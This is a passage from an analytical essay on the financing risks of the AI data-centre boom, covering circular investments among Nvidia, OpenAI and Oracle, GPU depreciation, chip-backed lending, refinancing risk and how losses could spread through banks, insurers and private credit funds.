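The first objection is that a supplier can make demand look more independent than it is. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, said a cynic would say of Nvidia, "These guys are just generating their own demand." Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

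The cynic's version does not fit Nvidia's figures well. Its revenue was $212 billion in the last two of those three quarters alone. Even if every dollar it invested had been spent on its chips, the investments would account for no more than about a quarter of its sales over the nine months, and some of the money went to companies that do not buy its chips. But a supplier's investment can also make others more willing to lend. In the IMF's sample, each dollar of equity came with more than two dollars of debt.

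The same dollars can also count as revenue more than once. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI pays the $1 billion to Oracle for computing power, and Oracle spends $600 million of it on Nvidia's chips. Oracle and Nvidia together report $1.6 billion of revenue, although no AI user has paid anything. Each company's accounts are correct, but an investor who adds up the industry's revenue to measure demand will overestimate it.

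If an AI lab fails, a supplier that has invested in it loses its stake and its customer at the same time, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk".

Outsiders also struggle to see who has promised what. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Spending May Not Be Sustainable* quotes the BIS's annual report, which describes "a complex web of private arrangements" and warns that companies may pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders each believe they have first claim on the same $500 million of chips, at least one is much less protected than it thinks.

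The IMF became more concerned about circular financing during 2026. In April it wrote that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". In October it listed a correction in AI shares and debt among the three main threats to markets and thought circular deals could make such a correction worse.

### Nvidia's stakes and guarantees

Nvidia is both the largest supplier and one of the largest investors in the industry. Lee calculates from its filings that its shareholdings in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, partly because it bought more and partly because prices rose. In September 2025, Nvidia signed an agreement to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI was to buy Nvidia's chips. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Nvidia would invest $30 billion. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic.

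Nvidia's guarantees could cost it more than its equity investments. In August 2026 it agreed to support the lease on a campus in southern Ohio, up to $105 billion. OpenAI will rent the campus for 20 years from SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). In return, Nvidia became the campus's only chip supplier (Hess (2026), *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*).

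The guarantee covers a first phase with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The equipment would cost about $119 billion at the same price per megawatt as Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus. If Nvidia received $100 billion of that at its usual margin, its gross profit would be about $75 billion. Nvidia is therefore accepting a small chance of a very large loss in order to make the sale.

By the same measure, the buildings and power connections would cost about $55 billion, roughly half the limit. The rest may cover years of rent or interest, or the campus may need its own power plants. Nvidia at first considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

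Lee describes the deal as a guarantee of OpenAI's rent, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reports that it covers the value of the data centres. If OpenAI failed while other companies still wanted the space, a guarantee of the buildings' value would cost Nvidia much less than a rent guarantee, because a new tenant would support that value. In a general slump there might be no new tenant, and the two guarantees would cost Nvidia almost the same.

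Chipmakers also often guarantee the future value of their processors when borrowers use them as collateral, according to 樊's summary of Federal Reserve findings. But each time a chipmaker releases a much faster processor, it reduces the value of the older ones it has guaranteed.

Nvidia's guarantees, including the Ohio campus, could cost it at most $118 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that it had paid nothing by that date and that the support takes effect gradually as the projects are built. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the third quarter, so it could cover the full amount with less than two quarters' profit at that rate. If its profit fell by 75%, it would need more than seven quarters.

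Nvidia's orders from suppliers are a larger burden than its guarantees. Its commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Subtracting the $118 billion of guarantees and another $32 billion promised to specialist cloud companies leaves $390 billion, most of which is probably for chips and parts. If several large customers stopped buying, Nvidia could be paying for chips it could not sell while also paying out on its guarantees.

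Nvidia may become more careful with its investments. Jensen Huang, who built them up, resigned as chief executive in November, and Kisner expects Kress to continue the strategy with "a little more conservatism". That would reduce Nvidia's risk, but smaller cloud companies that count on its support might find it harder to borrow.

### Platform companies as investors in the labs

The platform companies mostly supply computing power in return for their stakes. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Later fundraising has reduced Microsoft's percentage. At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 10% stake is worth $125 billion, nearly as much as Microsoft's operations brought in during its 2025 financial year.

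Amazon has backed both leading labs. Besides its $8 billion of convertible notes in Anthropic, it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which has promised Amazon more than $100 billion of business. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, sells it processors and conditionally backs some of its rent payments.

These companies can afford to lose their stakes. The larger risk comes from the data centres they have built for the labs' future orders, because much of that spending would be hard to reverse. But a platform company can offer spare capacity to its other cloud customers, which is hard for a company with only one or two large tenants.

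### Oracle's contract with OpenAI

Oracle has no comparable cushion. In September 2025 it announced a contract to sell OpenAI $300 billion of computing power over five years and agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on Nvidia's chips. Neuberger Berman reports that Oracle's shares rose 43% on the news, adding $234 billion to its market value.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion in late 2026 and nearly three times the cash Oracle's operations generated in its 2025 financial year. Oracle therefore needs OpenAI to grow quickly, or to keep finding investors, in order to be paid for what it has already sold.

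Oracle also has to pay landlords. In November 2025 it had $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, which would cost about $14.6 billion a year over 17 years. If the space had no tenant, the rent would take about 60% of the $24 billion of EBITDA Oracle earned in its 2025 financial year, before any interest or payments for chips. Some of the space is probably for other customers, but OpenAI is by far the largest customer.

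### If OpenAI failed

The table lists the main companies that would lose money if OpenAI stopped paying. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave are much smaller than the others, but CoreWeave has the least income to fall back on.

| Company | Money put into OpenAI | What OpenAI has agreed to buy | Other exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion agreed in 2026 | chips | Ohio guarantee of up to $105 billion |
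| Microsoft | about 27% of the shares in October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services | leases and data centres |
| Amazon | up to $50 billion agreed in 2026 | more than $100 billion of cloud services | data centres |
| Oracle | — | $300 billion of computing power | leases of 15 to 19 years |
| CoreWeave | — | up to $22.4 billion of computing power | loans for chips |
| SoftBank | a large stake, partly bought with borrowed money | rent on the Ohio campus | its own bonds |

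Nvidia's direct loss could reach $135 billion, slightly more than two quarters of its recent profit, if the shares it holds became worthless and it had to pay the full Ohio guarantee. It would also lose orders from Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy its chips to serve OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that Kress estimates the leading AI labs will provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, or roughly $16 billion a quarter at the latest rate. If her figure counts only what the labs buy directly, the lost sales would be larger. Nvidia's shareholders would bear most of these losses, since the company has little debt.

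SoftBank's lenders have less protection. Lee reports that SoftBank paid the last $10 billion of its investment in OpenAI on 1 October with money from bonds it sold in September. Furman's argument that shareholders take the first losses depends on them having invested their own money. SoftBank must repay its bondholders even if its OpenAI shares become worthless, and if OpenAI failed, SoftBank's energy company would also lose the tenant for its Ohio campus.

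How far the losses spread would depend on why OpenAI failed. If it had lost its customers to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more computing power, and Oracle could rent them some of OpenAI's data centres, perhaps at a lower price. Nvidia would keep selling chips, and the Ohio buildings would hold much of their value. If OpenAI had failed because people would not pay enough for AI, Anthropic would be in trouble too. Amazon and Nvidia, which have invested in both labs, would lose on both, and Oracle would have to compete for tenants with other owners of empty data centres.

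## Whether the income will last as long as the debt

If OpenAI left, its landlords would need new tenants for buildings that last about 30 years and chips that become outdated much sooner. Lenders who financed a building depend on long-term demand for space, while those who financed chips need to be repaid before newer processors reduce the chips' value.

### How fast AI chips lose value

Much of the evidence concerns the H100, a processor that Nvidia released in September 2022. Feeley reports that it rented for about $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $1.70 in October 2025. Comparing these prices exaggerates the fall, because the first is for customers who pay by the hour and the second is for one-year contracts. On a consistent measure, the price fell about 57% from late 2023. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index that fell 23% in nine months.

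SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had since climbed 40%, as demand for Anthropic's models set off a rush for chips. By September the rent on the trading platform Ornn had reached $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were renting the old ones instead.

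| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | about $8.00 | on demand | Feeley |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | rental index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | rental index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contracts | Feeley |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contracts | Feeley |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | trading platform | 정 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. In mid-October 2026 customers of specialist cloud companies paid $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

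In November, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary of The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. The Information's report described a sudden surplus. A new American export-control order had left more chips in the domestic market, while higher financing costs and construction bottlenecks had reduced demand from AI companies.

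Other prices moved less. On-demand rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said large clusters for training models were still getting more expensive.

Multi-year rents matter most to lenders, because those contracts repay the loans. The fall in these rents may be temporary, since it came partly from a change in policy and a shortage of finished buildings. But a cloud company that had to sign new contracts in November may earn the lower rent for three to five years.

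Over a longer period, scarcity has affected rental prices more than age has. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices from October 2024 to early November 2026. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023. Only the oldest group became cheaper, with its median falling from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed from month to month, so part of the rise probably reflects the addition of more expensive models.

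Resale prices eventually fall much further. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on reusing old processors, reports prices from eBay. By March 2026 Nvidia's V100, released in 2018, had lost 99.4% of its launch price and sold for $60. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2% and sold for $1,900. That is an average loss of about 48% a year for the V100 and 27% for the A100.

The paper also found that chips lose value faster as they get older, so the V100's worse record may be due mostly to its two extra years of age. That pattern favours lenders, who are owed the most while the chips are new. However, eBay prices for single cards are a poor guide to the price of a working cluster, and nobody has yet had to sell a very large cluster quickly.

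### The dispute over useful lives

A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them. If it buys $10 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years, it records $1.67 billion of depreciation a year. If it assumes three years, it records $3.33 billion a year, which lowers its yearly profit before tax by $1.67 billion but doesn't change its cash.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in 2025 that large technology companies were overstating the useful life of their computing equipment to inflate their profits. CoreWeave assumes six years, according to Feeley, while its competitor Nebius used four years until January 2026 and now uses five.

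The H100 is the best evidence against Burry so far, because four years after its release it was renting for more than it had the year before. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* offers a reason older chips might keep earning income. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and the cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. These models do not always need the newest processors, so demand for them can keep older chips in use. Ornn runs a market in computing time, so it benefits if people trust older chips.

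Economists measure depreciation differently from accountants. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the rate at which an asset's rental value declines with age. By that measure, a chip can work for six years, as CoreWeave assumes, and still lose most of its value in three. If $10 billion of chips lose 35% of their value a year, they are worth $2.7 billion after three years, but a company that depreciates them evenly over six years still lists them at $5 billion on its balance sheet.

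Depreciation would matter much less if chips paid for themselves quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data centre earned back its cost in about one year at the on-demand prices of October 2025, with a wide margin of error. As a hypothetical example, a rack of 72 Nvidia processors, which costs about $3 million, might bring in $4 million a year if customers rented it every hour at the on-demand price. If they rented it for 60% of the hours at two-thirds of that price, it would bring in $1.6 million, before electricity and other costs. CoreWeave only roughly broke even before interest in 2025, which suggests that most owners are far from earning back their costs in a year.

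### Borrowing against chips

If a borrower stops paying a loan secured on chips, the lender can take over the chips and rent or sell them. The loan is safe as long as the chips are worth more than the remaining debt, so the lender wants the debt to shrink at least as fast as the chips lose value.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan, which it repays in five payments of $1.6 billion. The table compares the debt with the value of the chips at three rates of depreciation. The lowest rate is the average for the A100, and the highest is the average for the V100. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

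| Years after purchase | Still owed | Chips losing 27% a year | Chips losing 35% a year | Chips losing 48% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

If the chips lose 35% of their value a year, they barely cover the loan after one year. They fall short by about $0.6 billion after two years and $0.5 billion after three, and cover it again after four. At 27% they cover the loan throughout, and at 48% they fall short until the final payment. Even at 35%, a lender forced to sell after two years at 30% below the normal price would recover about $3 billion of the $4.8 billion it is owed.

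If a borrower defaults, a lender may prefer to run the chips instead of selling them. In June 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, borrowed $5 billion on terms that let the lenders take over its 200,000-chip cluster near Memphis if it defaults, and rent it out until they have recovered their money. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that lenders would want to do this. About 9% of data-centre processors fail each year, or about 18,000 chips in a cluster of that size, and the staff who know how to keep it running might leave with the borrower.

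Nvidia argues that lenders are too cautious. In August 2026 it announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms, including Blackstone, Apollo and KKR, to raise more than $500 billion over time for chip-backed financing. Nvidia wants a market like aircraft leasing, where lenders trust that another airline will take a returned plane. It says its most specialised chips can earn revenue for a decade.

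*Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Reuters, in Gulf Times, 2026) reports that many banks and credit managers want larger guarantees than Nvidia first proposed, or contracts with investment-grade customers. Nvidia had said that in some deals it would guarantee no more than 25% of the chips' residual value. If that means a floor of 25% of the purchase price, the floor would be $2.5 billion in the example where the chips lose 35% of their value each year. The chips would still be worth more than that after two and three years, so the guarantee would pay nothing in the years when the lender has a shortfall.

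### What a long customer contract changes

Suppose a platform company agrees to rent all the chips in the example for five years at $3.2 billion a year, whether it uses them or not. Running costs are $0.6 billion a year, which leaves $2.6 billion a year for the loan. At 9% interest, the largest yearly loan payment is $2.3 billion, in the first year. The rent therefore covers every payment, so the lender has in effect lent to the platform company, and the resale value of the chips matters only if that company stops paying.

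If the contract lasts only three years, the cloud company still owes $3.2 billion when it ends. The fourth payment is $1.9 billion including interest, and the new rent will cover it only if it is no more than 22% below the old one. A fall of 35%, in the middle of the range for multi-year rents in November, would leave the company about $0.7 billion short over the last two years. The roughly $1.3 billion left over from the first three years would cover that gap, but only if the loan's terms had stopped the company from spending it on more chips.

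CoreWeave has borrowed in both ways, as Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026) explains. Lenders on its March 2026 loan of up to $8.5 billion have a claim on the chips, the customer's contract and the data-centre leases. CoreWeave repays principal monthly once the project is running steadily. It mostly does not guarantee the debt, so the lenders depend on the contract. A separate $2.6 billion loan, which CoreWeave took out in August and guarantees in full, outlasts its customer contracts by about two years.

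Lenders charge less when the customer behind a loan has strong credit. Feeley reports that the March loan cost 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate and the August loan 5.5 points, on broadly the same chips. The customers behind the August loan have weak credit ratings or none. If CoreWeave draws the full $2.6 billion, the higher rate would cost it about $85 million more a year.

### How much revenue the build-out needs

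Contracts only move the risk to the customers, who must earn enough from AI to pay the rent. David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, gives a widely discussed estimate of how much they need to earn in *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). He starts with the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expect the platform companies to spend on data centres in 2026. He assumes that cloud companies and sellers of AI products together need a margin of 50%, so only half of what end customers pay is left to cover the data centres. End customers must therefore pay about $1.5 trillion.

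He gets the same answer from Nvidia's sales by doubling its projected annualised data-centre revenue to include buildings and other equipment, then doubling it again for the margin. That answer implies Nvidia sales of about $375 billion a year.

The $1.5 trillion is the revenue needed over the life of the equipment bought in one year, or $300 billion a year for five years. But the companies plan to keep spending. If they spent $750 billion every year, customers would eventually have to pay for five years' worth of equipment at once, which would take $1.5 trillion a year. Cahn estimates that everything built since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 needs about $3 trillion in revenue over its lifetime.

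Earlier in 2026 the venture investor Tunguz used a different method to calculate that $431 billion of spending would need $180 billion of revenue a year for five years, assuming a 60% gross margin and 5% interest. He added $86 billion a year to recover the cost and about $22 billion of interest, then divided the total by 0.6. The same calculation for $750 billion of spending gives about $313 billion a year, close to Cahn's figure.

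Some of these assumptions make the requirement too high. About a third of a campus is buildings and power equipment, which will still earn money after the chips are gone. Some of the spending also supports ordinary cloud services, Amazon's retail business and Meta's advertising, which earn money even if nobody pays for AI directly.

The 50% margin probably makes the estimate of required revenue too low. Anthropic spent about 48% of its revenue on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, and its suppliers had to pay for electricity and staff out of that. If those costs and the suppliers' profit took a quarter of the 48%, 36% of what Anthropic's customers paid would be left to cover data centres. At that rate, $750 billion of spending would need almost $2.1 trillion of revenue. Labs also cannot save much by slowing their research. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence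 Capital* argues that a model's value depends on how it compares with competitors' models, so a developer that stops improving falls behind as fast as the others advance.

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $118 billion a year in revenue at recent rates, or nearly $140 billion if both count partner sales in full. Both totals leave out AI products from Google, Microsoft and many smaller firms, but they are well short of the $300 billion a year needed for the 2026 equipment alone. If the two labs' revenue doubled every year, it would reach $1.5 trillion in less than four years. At 50% growth a year, it would take more than six years, which is longer than many of the chips will last. Schmedders cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return.

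The best reply to doubts about AI income is that revenue has repeatedly grown faster than sceptics expected. Tunguz put total AI revenue at $35 billion and thought the spending assumed fivefold growth in five years. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now take in more than three times that $35 billion. In September 2023, Cahn first estimated that AI companies needed $200 billion in revenue to earn back the spending, an amount the two companies would now take in within about 20 months. He accepts that AI coding tools offer a clearer way to earn back the spending than existed when he began.

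But his estimate of the requirement has also risen seven and a half times since 2023, because the companies kept building. Revenue can catch up with past spending and still be too low for current spending. The speed of growth matters more to lenders than to shareholders, who can wait until 2032 for their profit. A lender who makes a five-year loan in 2026 needs the money back by 2031.

### When a sound project cannot refinance

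Some borrowers plan to repay part or all of a loan by taking out a new one when it falls due. Refinancing risk is the chance that lenders will then refuse, or offer much less money.

The $2.6 billion building described earlier earns $240 million a year after running costs, easily enough to cover the $140 million of interest on its $2.0 billion loan. But suppose the whole loan falls due when lenders have become nervous about AI and will lend only six times yearly earnings, or $1.44 billion. Even with the building full and a tenant that has never missed a payment, the owner would have to find another $560 million, nearly as much as it first invested, or default.

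The existing lenders will often extend the loan, because seizing a profitable building in a bad market would help neither them nor the owner, but they can demand a higher rate in return. At 11%, interest would take $220 million of the $240 million and leave the owner $20 million.

Loans that the borrower repays steadily from rent avoid most of this risk, so the maturity date is only a partial guide.

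| Debt | Amount | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Typical private credit loan to an AI company | $169 million on average | a little under five years after signing |
| CoreWeave's chip loan of August 2026 | $2.6 billion | September 2031 |
| CoreWeave's chip loan of March 2026 | up to $8.5 billion | March 2032, after steady repayments |
| Bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus | $27 billion | 2049 |
| Alphabet's longest bonds | part of a sterling issue | 2126 |

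The platform companies face the least refinancing risk because most of their bonds have long terms. Weaker borrowers are more exposed. By Feeley's count, close to half of the roughly $80 billion of data-centre bonds issued in 2026 are rated below investment grade. Most private loans signed between 2024 and 2026 will fall due between 2029 and 2031, when OpenAI and Anthropic also have their largest payments to make. If the labs were struggling then, many borrowers would need new loans just as lenders had reason to refuse them.

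### Late buildings

If a data centre is finished late, its loan can come due before the building has earned anything. In late 2025, Cahn forecast in Sequoia's *AI in 2026* that many data-centre projects would fall behind schedule. A year later, Duprey (2026) wrote in *Wall Street May Have Lost $2.5 Trillion* that some of the buildings meant for Nvidia's chips were still only plans.

Power is a common cause of delay. In September 2026 Oracle gave formal notice of force majeure, meaning events outside its control, over the New Mexico campus it leases. If the parties agree that power delays qualify, Oracle could put off paying rent for up to three years, according to Feeley. Oracle says such notices are routine and do not prove that the project is late. The project's debt was still trading near 90 cents on the dollar in September and later fell to about 80.

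For the building in the example, three years without rent would add $420 million of interest, equal to 70% of the owner's original investment. The owner would have to pay it from other funds or persuade the lenders to add it to the loan. The tenant might also leave, if its lease allowed it to cancel because the building was late.

A late building costs even more if the chips have already arrived. If chips lose 35% of their value a year, $10 billion of them left in a warehouse for six months would lose about $1.9 billion before a customer used them, which is nearly all of the cloud company's own $2 billion.

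## Who holds the debt and how losses could spread

When a borrower defaults, the loss can fall on people who never lent to it directly. A teachers' pension fund may own part of a private credit fund, which lends to a cloud company, which rents chips to OpenAI. The harm depends on how much each holder in the chain has borrowed and how quickly its investors or depositors can ask for their money back.

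The table lists the main holders and the size of each group's whole business, of which AI is usually a small part. Most of the sizes come from *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 stability report. The last row covers business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend mainly to smaller firms, many of which are themselves listed on a stock exchange. The BDC total is calculated from figures in *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), a BIS bulletin.

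| Holder | AI debt it typically holds | Size of the whole group | Who can withdraw money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | construction loans, credit lines, loans to funds and project vehicles | $29.2 trillion of assets, including credit unions | depositors, at once |
| Life insurers | bonds of project vehicles, private credit | $11.2 trillion of assets | policyholders, often for a fee |
| Pension funds | investment-grade bonds, stakes in private funds | not in the Fed's table | almost nobody before retirement |
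| Bond funds | corporate bonds, including high-yield bonds | part of the $23.6 trillion in mutual funds | investors, every day |
| Private credit funds | loans they negotiate directly | more than $2.2 trillion of assets | almost nobody for four to eight years |
| BDCs | loans to smaller firms | about $575 billion of loans | nobody at listed funds, some investors each quarter at others |

### The largest banks

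The Fed found in November that the largest American bank groups have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to the companies and funds behind the AI build-out. According to Lichtenberg, this includes exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related project vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. High-yield bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private lenders hold the riskier slices of the data-centre debt.

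The trillion-dollar total overstates how much of the banks' lending depends on AI. A loan to Microsoft presumably counts in full, although Microsoft could repay it from its software income. A credit line to a private fund may also count in full, even if the fund has only a few data-centre loans. By the end of 2025, banks had committed $2.6 trillion to non-bank financial firms, including about $650 billion to private equity firms, BDCs and private credit funds. If the Fed included much of that $650 billion, it could make up a large part of the trillion.

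The eight largest American banks had roughly $1 trillion of core capital at the end of 2025, by their own accounts. The Fed's group probably includes more banks, so its exposure is probably somewhat smaller than its capital. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of $1 trillion in exposure and the banks lost 60% of the defaulted amount, the loss would be $60 billion, or about 6% of the eight banks' capital.

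EconoTimes notes that the Fed's annual stress test covers these exposures. In the 2025 test, the Fed assumed a recession that would cost 22 large banks more than $550 billion and reduce their core capital from 13.4% of risk-weighted assets to 11.6%, above the 4.5% minimum. That loss is about four times the top of Hepp's range for permanent losses on AI lending by all lenders, not only banks.

The test is less informative about losses that reach a bank through a fund, because the bank may not know everything the fund owns. The Fed has also had trouble classifying these borrowers. When its staff reclassified them using data from outside vendors, their estimate of bank commitments to private equity, BDCs and private credit rose by $261 billion, all of which the Fed had previously counted under other categories.

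### Insurers and European bondholders

Life insurers are natural buyers of data-centre bonds because they owe pensions and death benefits decades from now and want income that lasts as long. The Fed reports that they have steadily bought more risky and hard-to-sell assets over the past decade and have helped private credit grow. Leverage at the largest life insurers is also high by historical standards.

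Project vehicles have increased these holdings. In Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026), BIS officials say the vehicles strengthen the links between platform companies and non-bank investors. An insurer that owns Beignet's bonds has in effect lent to Meta, but its list of holdings would show only Beignet's name.

European investors are exposed partly through ordinary bonds. Alphabet, for example, has borrowed in euros, sterling and Swiss francs as well as dollars, which suits European insurers and pension funds that pay benefits in those currencies. The ECB published a separate study, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), alongside its November review.

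These bondholders can lose money without a default. If investors demand an extra percentage point of yield on a ten-year bond that pays 4%, its price falls by nearly 8%. An insurer that keeps the bond to maturity still gets all its money back, but a bond fund must report the loss at once, and its investors may then withdraw their money.

### What private lenders charge

Aldasoro and colleagues put private credit funds' loans to AI-related firms at more than $200 billion, almost 8% of the funds' lending, in January 2026. They estimate that these loans could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. On average, the AI firms paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. The difference was insignificant both before and after the economists accounted for each loan's size, length and security and the borrower's age and location.

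Lenders may have judged the risk correctly, and AI firms may be about as safe as other private borrowers. Many of them are ordinary software businesses, and lenders took collateral on 46% of AI loans, compared with 48% of other loans. Alternatively, lenders may have been competing for deals and charged too little. The extra 0.1 percentage points brings in only about $200 million a year on $200 billion of loans. If lenders lose 60% of a loan when a borrower defaults, that income covers one additional default a year for every 600 loans.

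The average is inconclusive for data centres because it also includes software firms. CoreWeave's August 2026 loan gives some support to the second reading. It cost 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark, less than the average private loan in January, even though it runs longer than the customer contracts and those customers have weak credit ratings or none. CoreWeave guaranteed the debt in full, but a guarantee from a company whose bonds yield about 15% is worth much less than one from Meta.

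According to *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026), the BIS also warned in its June 2026 annual report that AI money flows through loosely regulated private credit. Banks must report each large loan to their supervisors, but outsiders learn about most private loans only if the lender or borrower chooses to disclose them.

### Direct losses

Trouble spreads most simply when lenders lose money on their own loans. Hepp's severe scenario, with permanent losses of $60 billion to $140 billion, is a reasonable guide to the scale. Even the top of that range is small next to the trillions of dollars that insurers, bond funds and banks manage. American banks had $300 billion of unrealised losses on their bond holdings at the end of 2025, mostly because interest rates had risen, and the Fed still considered the banking system sound.

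But the losses would not fall evenly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related firms account for only about 5% of the average private credit fund's loans, and that about 20% of funds lend to such firms. If the 5% average includes funds that lend nothing to AI firms, the funds that do lend to them have, on average, about a quarter of their loans in AI.

Low leverage protects the banks that lend to private credit funds. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of loans, including $250 million to AI firms, financed with $500 million from investors and $500 million from a bank. If the AI loans lose 40% of their value, the fund loses $100 million. Its investors lose 20%, a bad result for a fund they may have bought for steady income. The bank loses nothing, because the fund still has $900 million of loans to cover its $500 million debt.

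A life insurer has much less capital for each dollar of assets. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets, $9 billion of capital and $4 billion of bonds from project vehicles. If a quarter of these bonds default and the insurer recovers 60 cents on the dollar, it loses $400 million, or about 4% of its capital. Rating agencies would probably also downgrade some of the other $3 billion, and American insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. The insurer could absorb the loss and meet the higher capital requirement, but it could buy fewer risky assets for a while.

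Banks can also lose money on loans they intended to sell. If all $38 billion of construction debt for Oracle's leased sites were worth 80 cents on the dollar, like the debt for the New Mexico site, the lenders would lose a total of $7.6 billion, which JPMorgan alone earns in less than two months. Direct losses could close some private funds and strain some insurers, but on these numbers they would not by themselves stop the financial system from working.

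### Forced sales

Hedge funds are the holders most likely to have to sell quickly, as Barr warned. Their borrowing is at a record, and the Federal Reserve found that the largest funds borrow the most. But hedge funds mainly hold shares, government bonds and derivatives, so if AI shares fall, their sales are more likely to spread the fall to the government bond market than to data-centre loans. The worst week of November 2026 followed this pattern, with limited effects elsewhere.

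Barr's argument about opacity also applies to voluntary sales. In his Milan speech, which Lichtenberg quotes, he warned that a selloff can get worse when investors cannot tell who bears the risk. For example, an investor who doesn't know which of ten funds holds the bad loans may sell its stakes in all ten.

Most private credit funds lock in their investors' money for the life of the loans, around four to eight years, which strongly protects them from having to sell loans to repay investors early. A pension fund that wants to leave can offer its stake to another investor at a discount, but then only the pension fund bears the loss.

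How investors leave a business development company (BDC) depends on whether it is listed. Investors in a listed BDC sell their shares to other investors, so the share price falls but the fund keeps its loans. Unlisted BDCs usually buy back a limited number of shares each quarter, often 5% of the total. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1.2 billion and the limit is 5%, the fund pays out $500 million and the other $700 million must wait. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's November report, BDC prices have fallen recently, funds are still limiting withdrawals, and more money is leaving than arriving.

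The withdrawal limits are working as intended, because they prevent a rush to sell loans that have few buyers. But investors who cannot get their money out of one fund may take it from another that pays at once, even if that fund owns nothing risky. The BDC may also draw on its bank credit lines to pay investors who leave. Bank commitments to private equity, BDCs and private credit grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 14% for non-bank firms as a whole.

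Ordinary bond funds have the weakest protection against forced selling. They let investors withdraw every day but may need weeks to sell their riskier bonds at a fair price. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, investors took more than $200 billion out of American bond funds, and the outflow slowed only after the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds. High-yield bond funds hold some of the riskiest data-centre debt, so an AI bust could start a similar rush. Such withdrawals look like the most dangerous cause of forced selling for credit markets. But the 2020 outflow came from a shock that hit the whole economy at once, and a loss on data centres would not do that.

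### A halt in new lending

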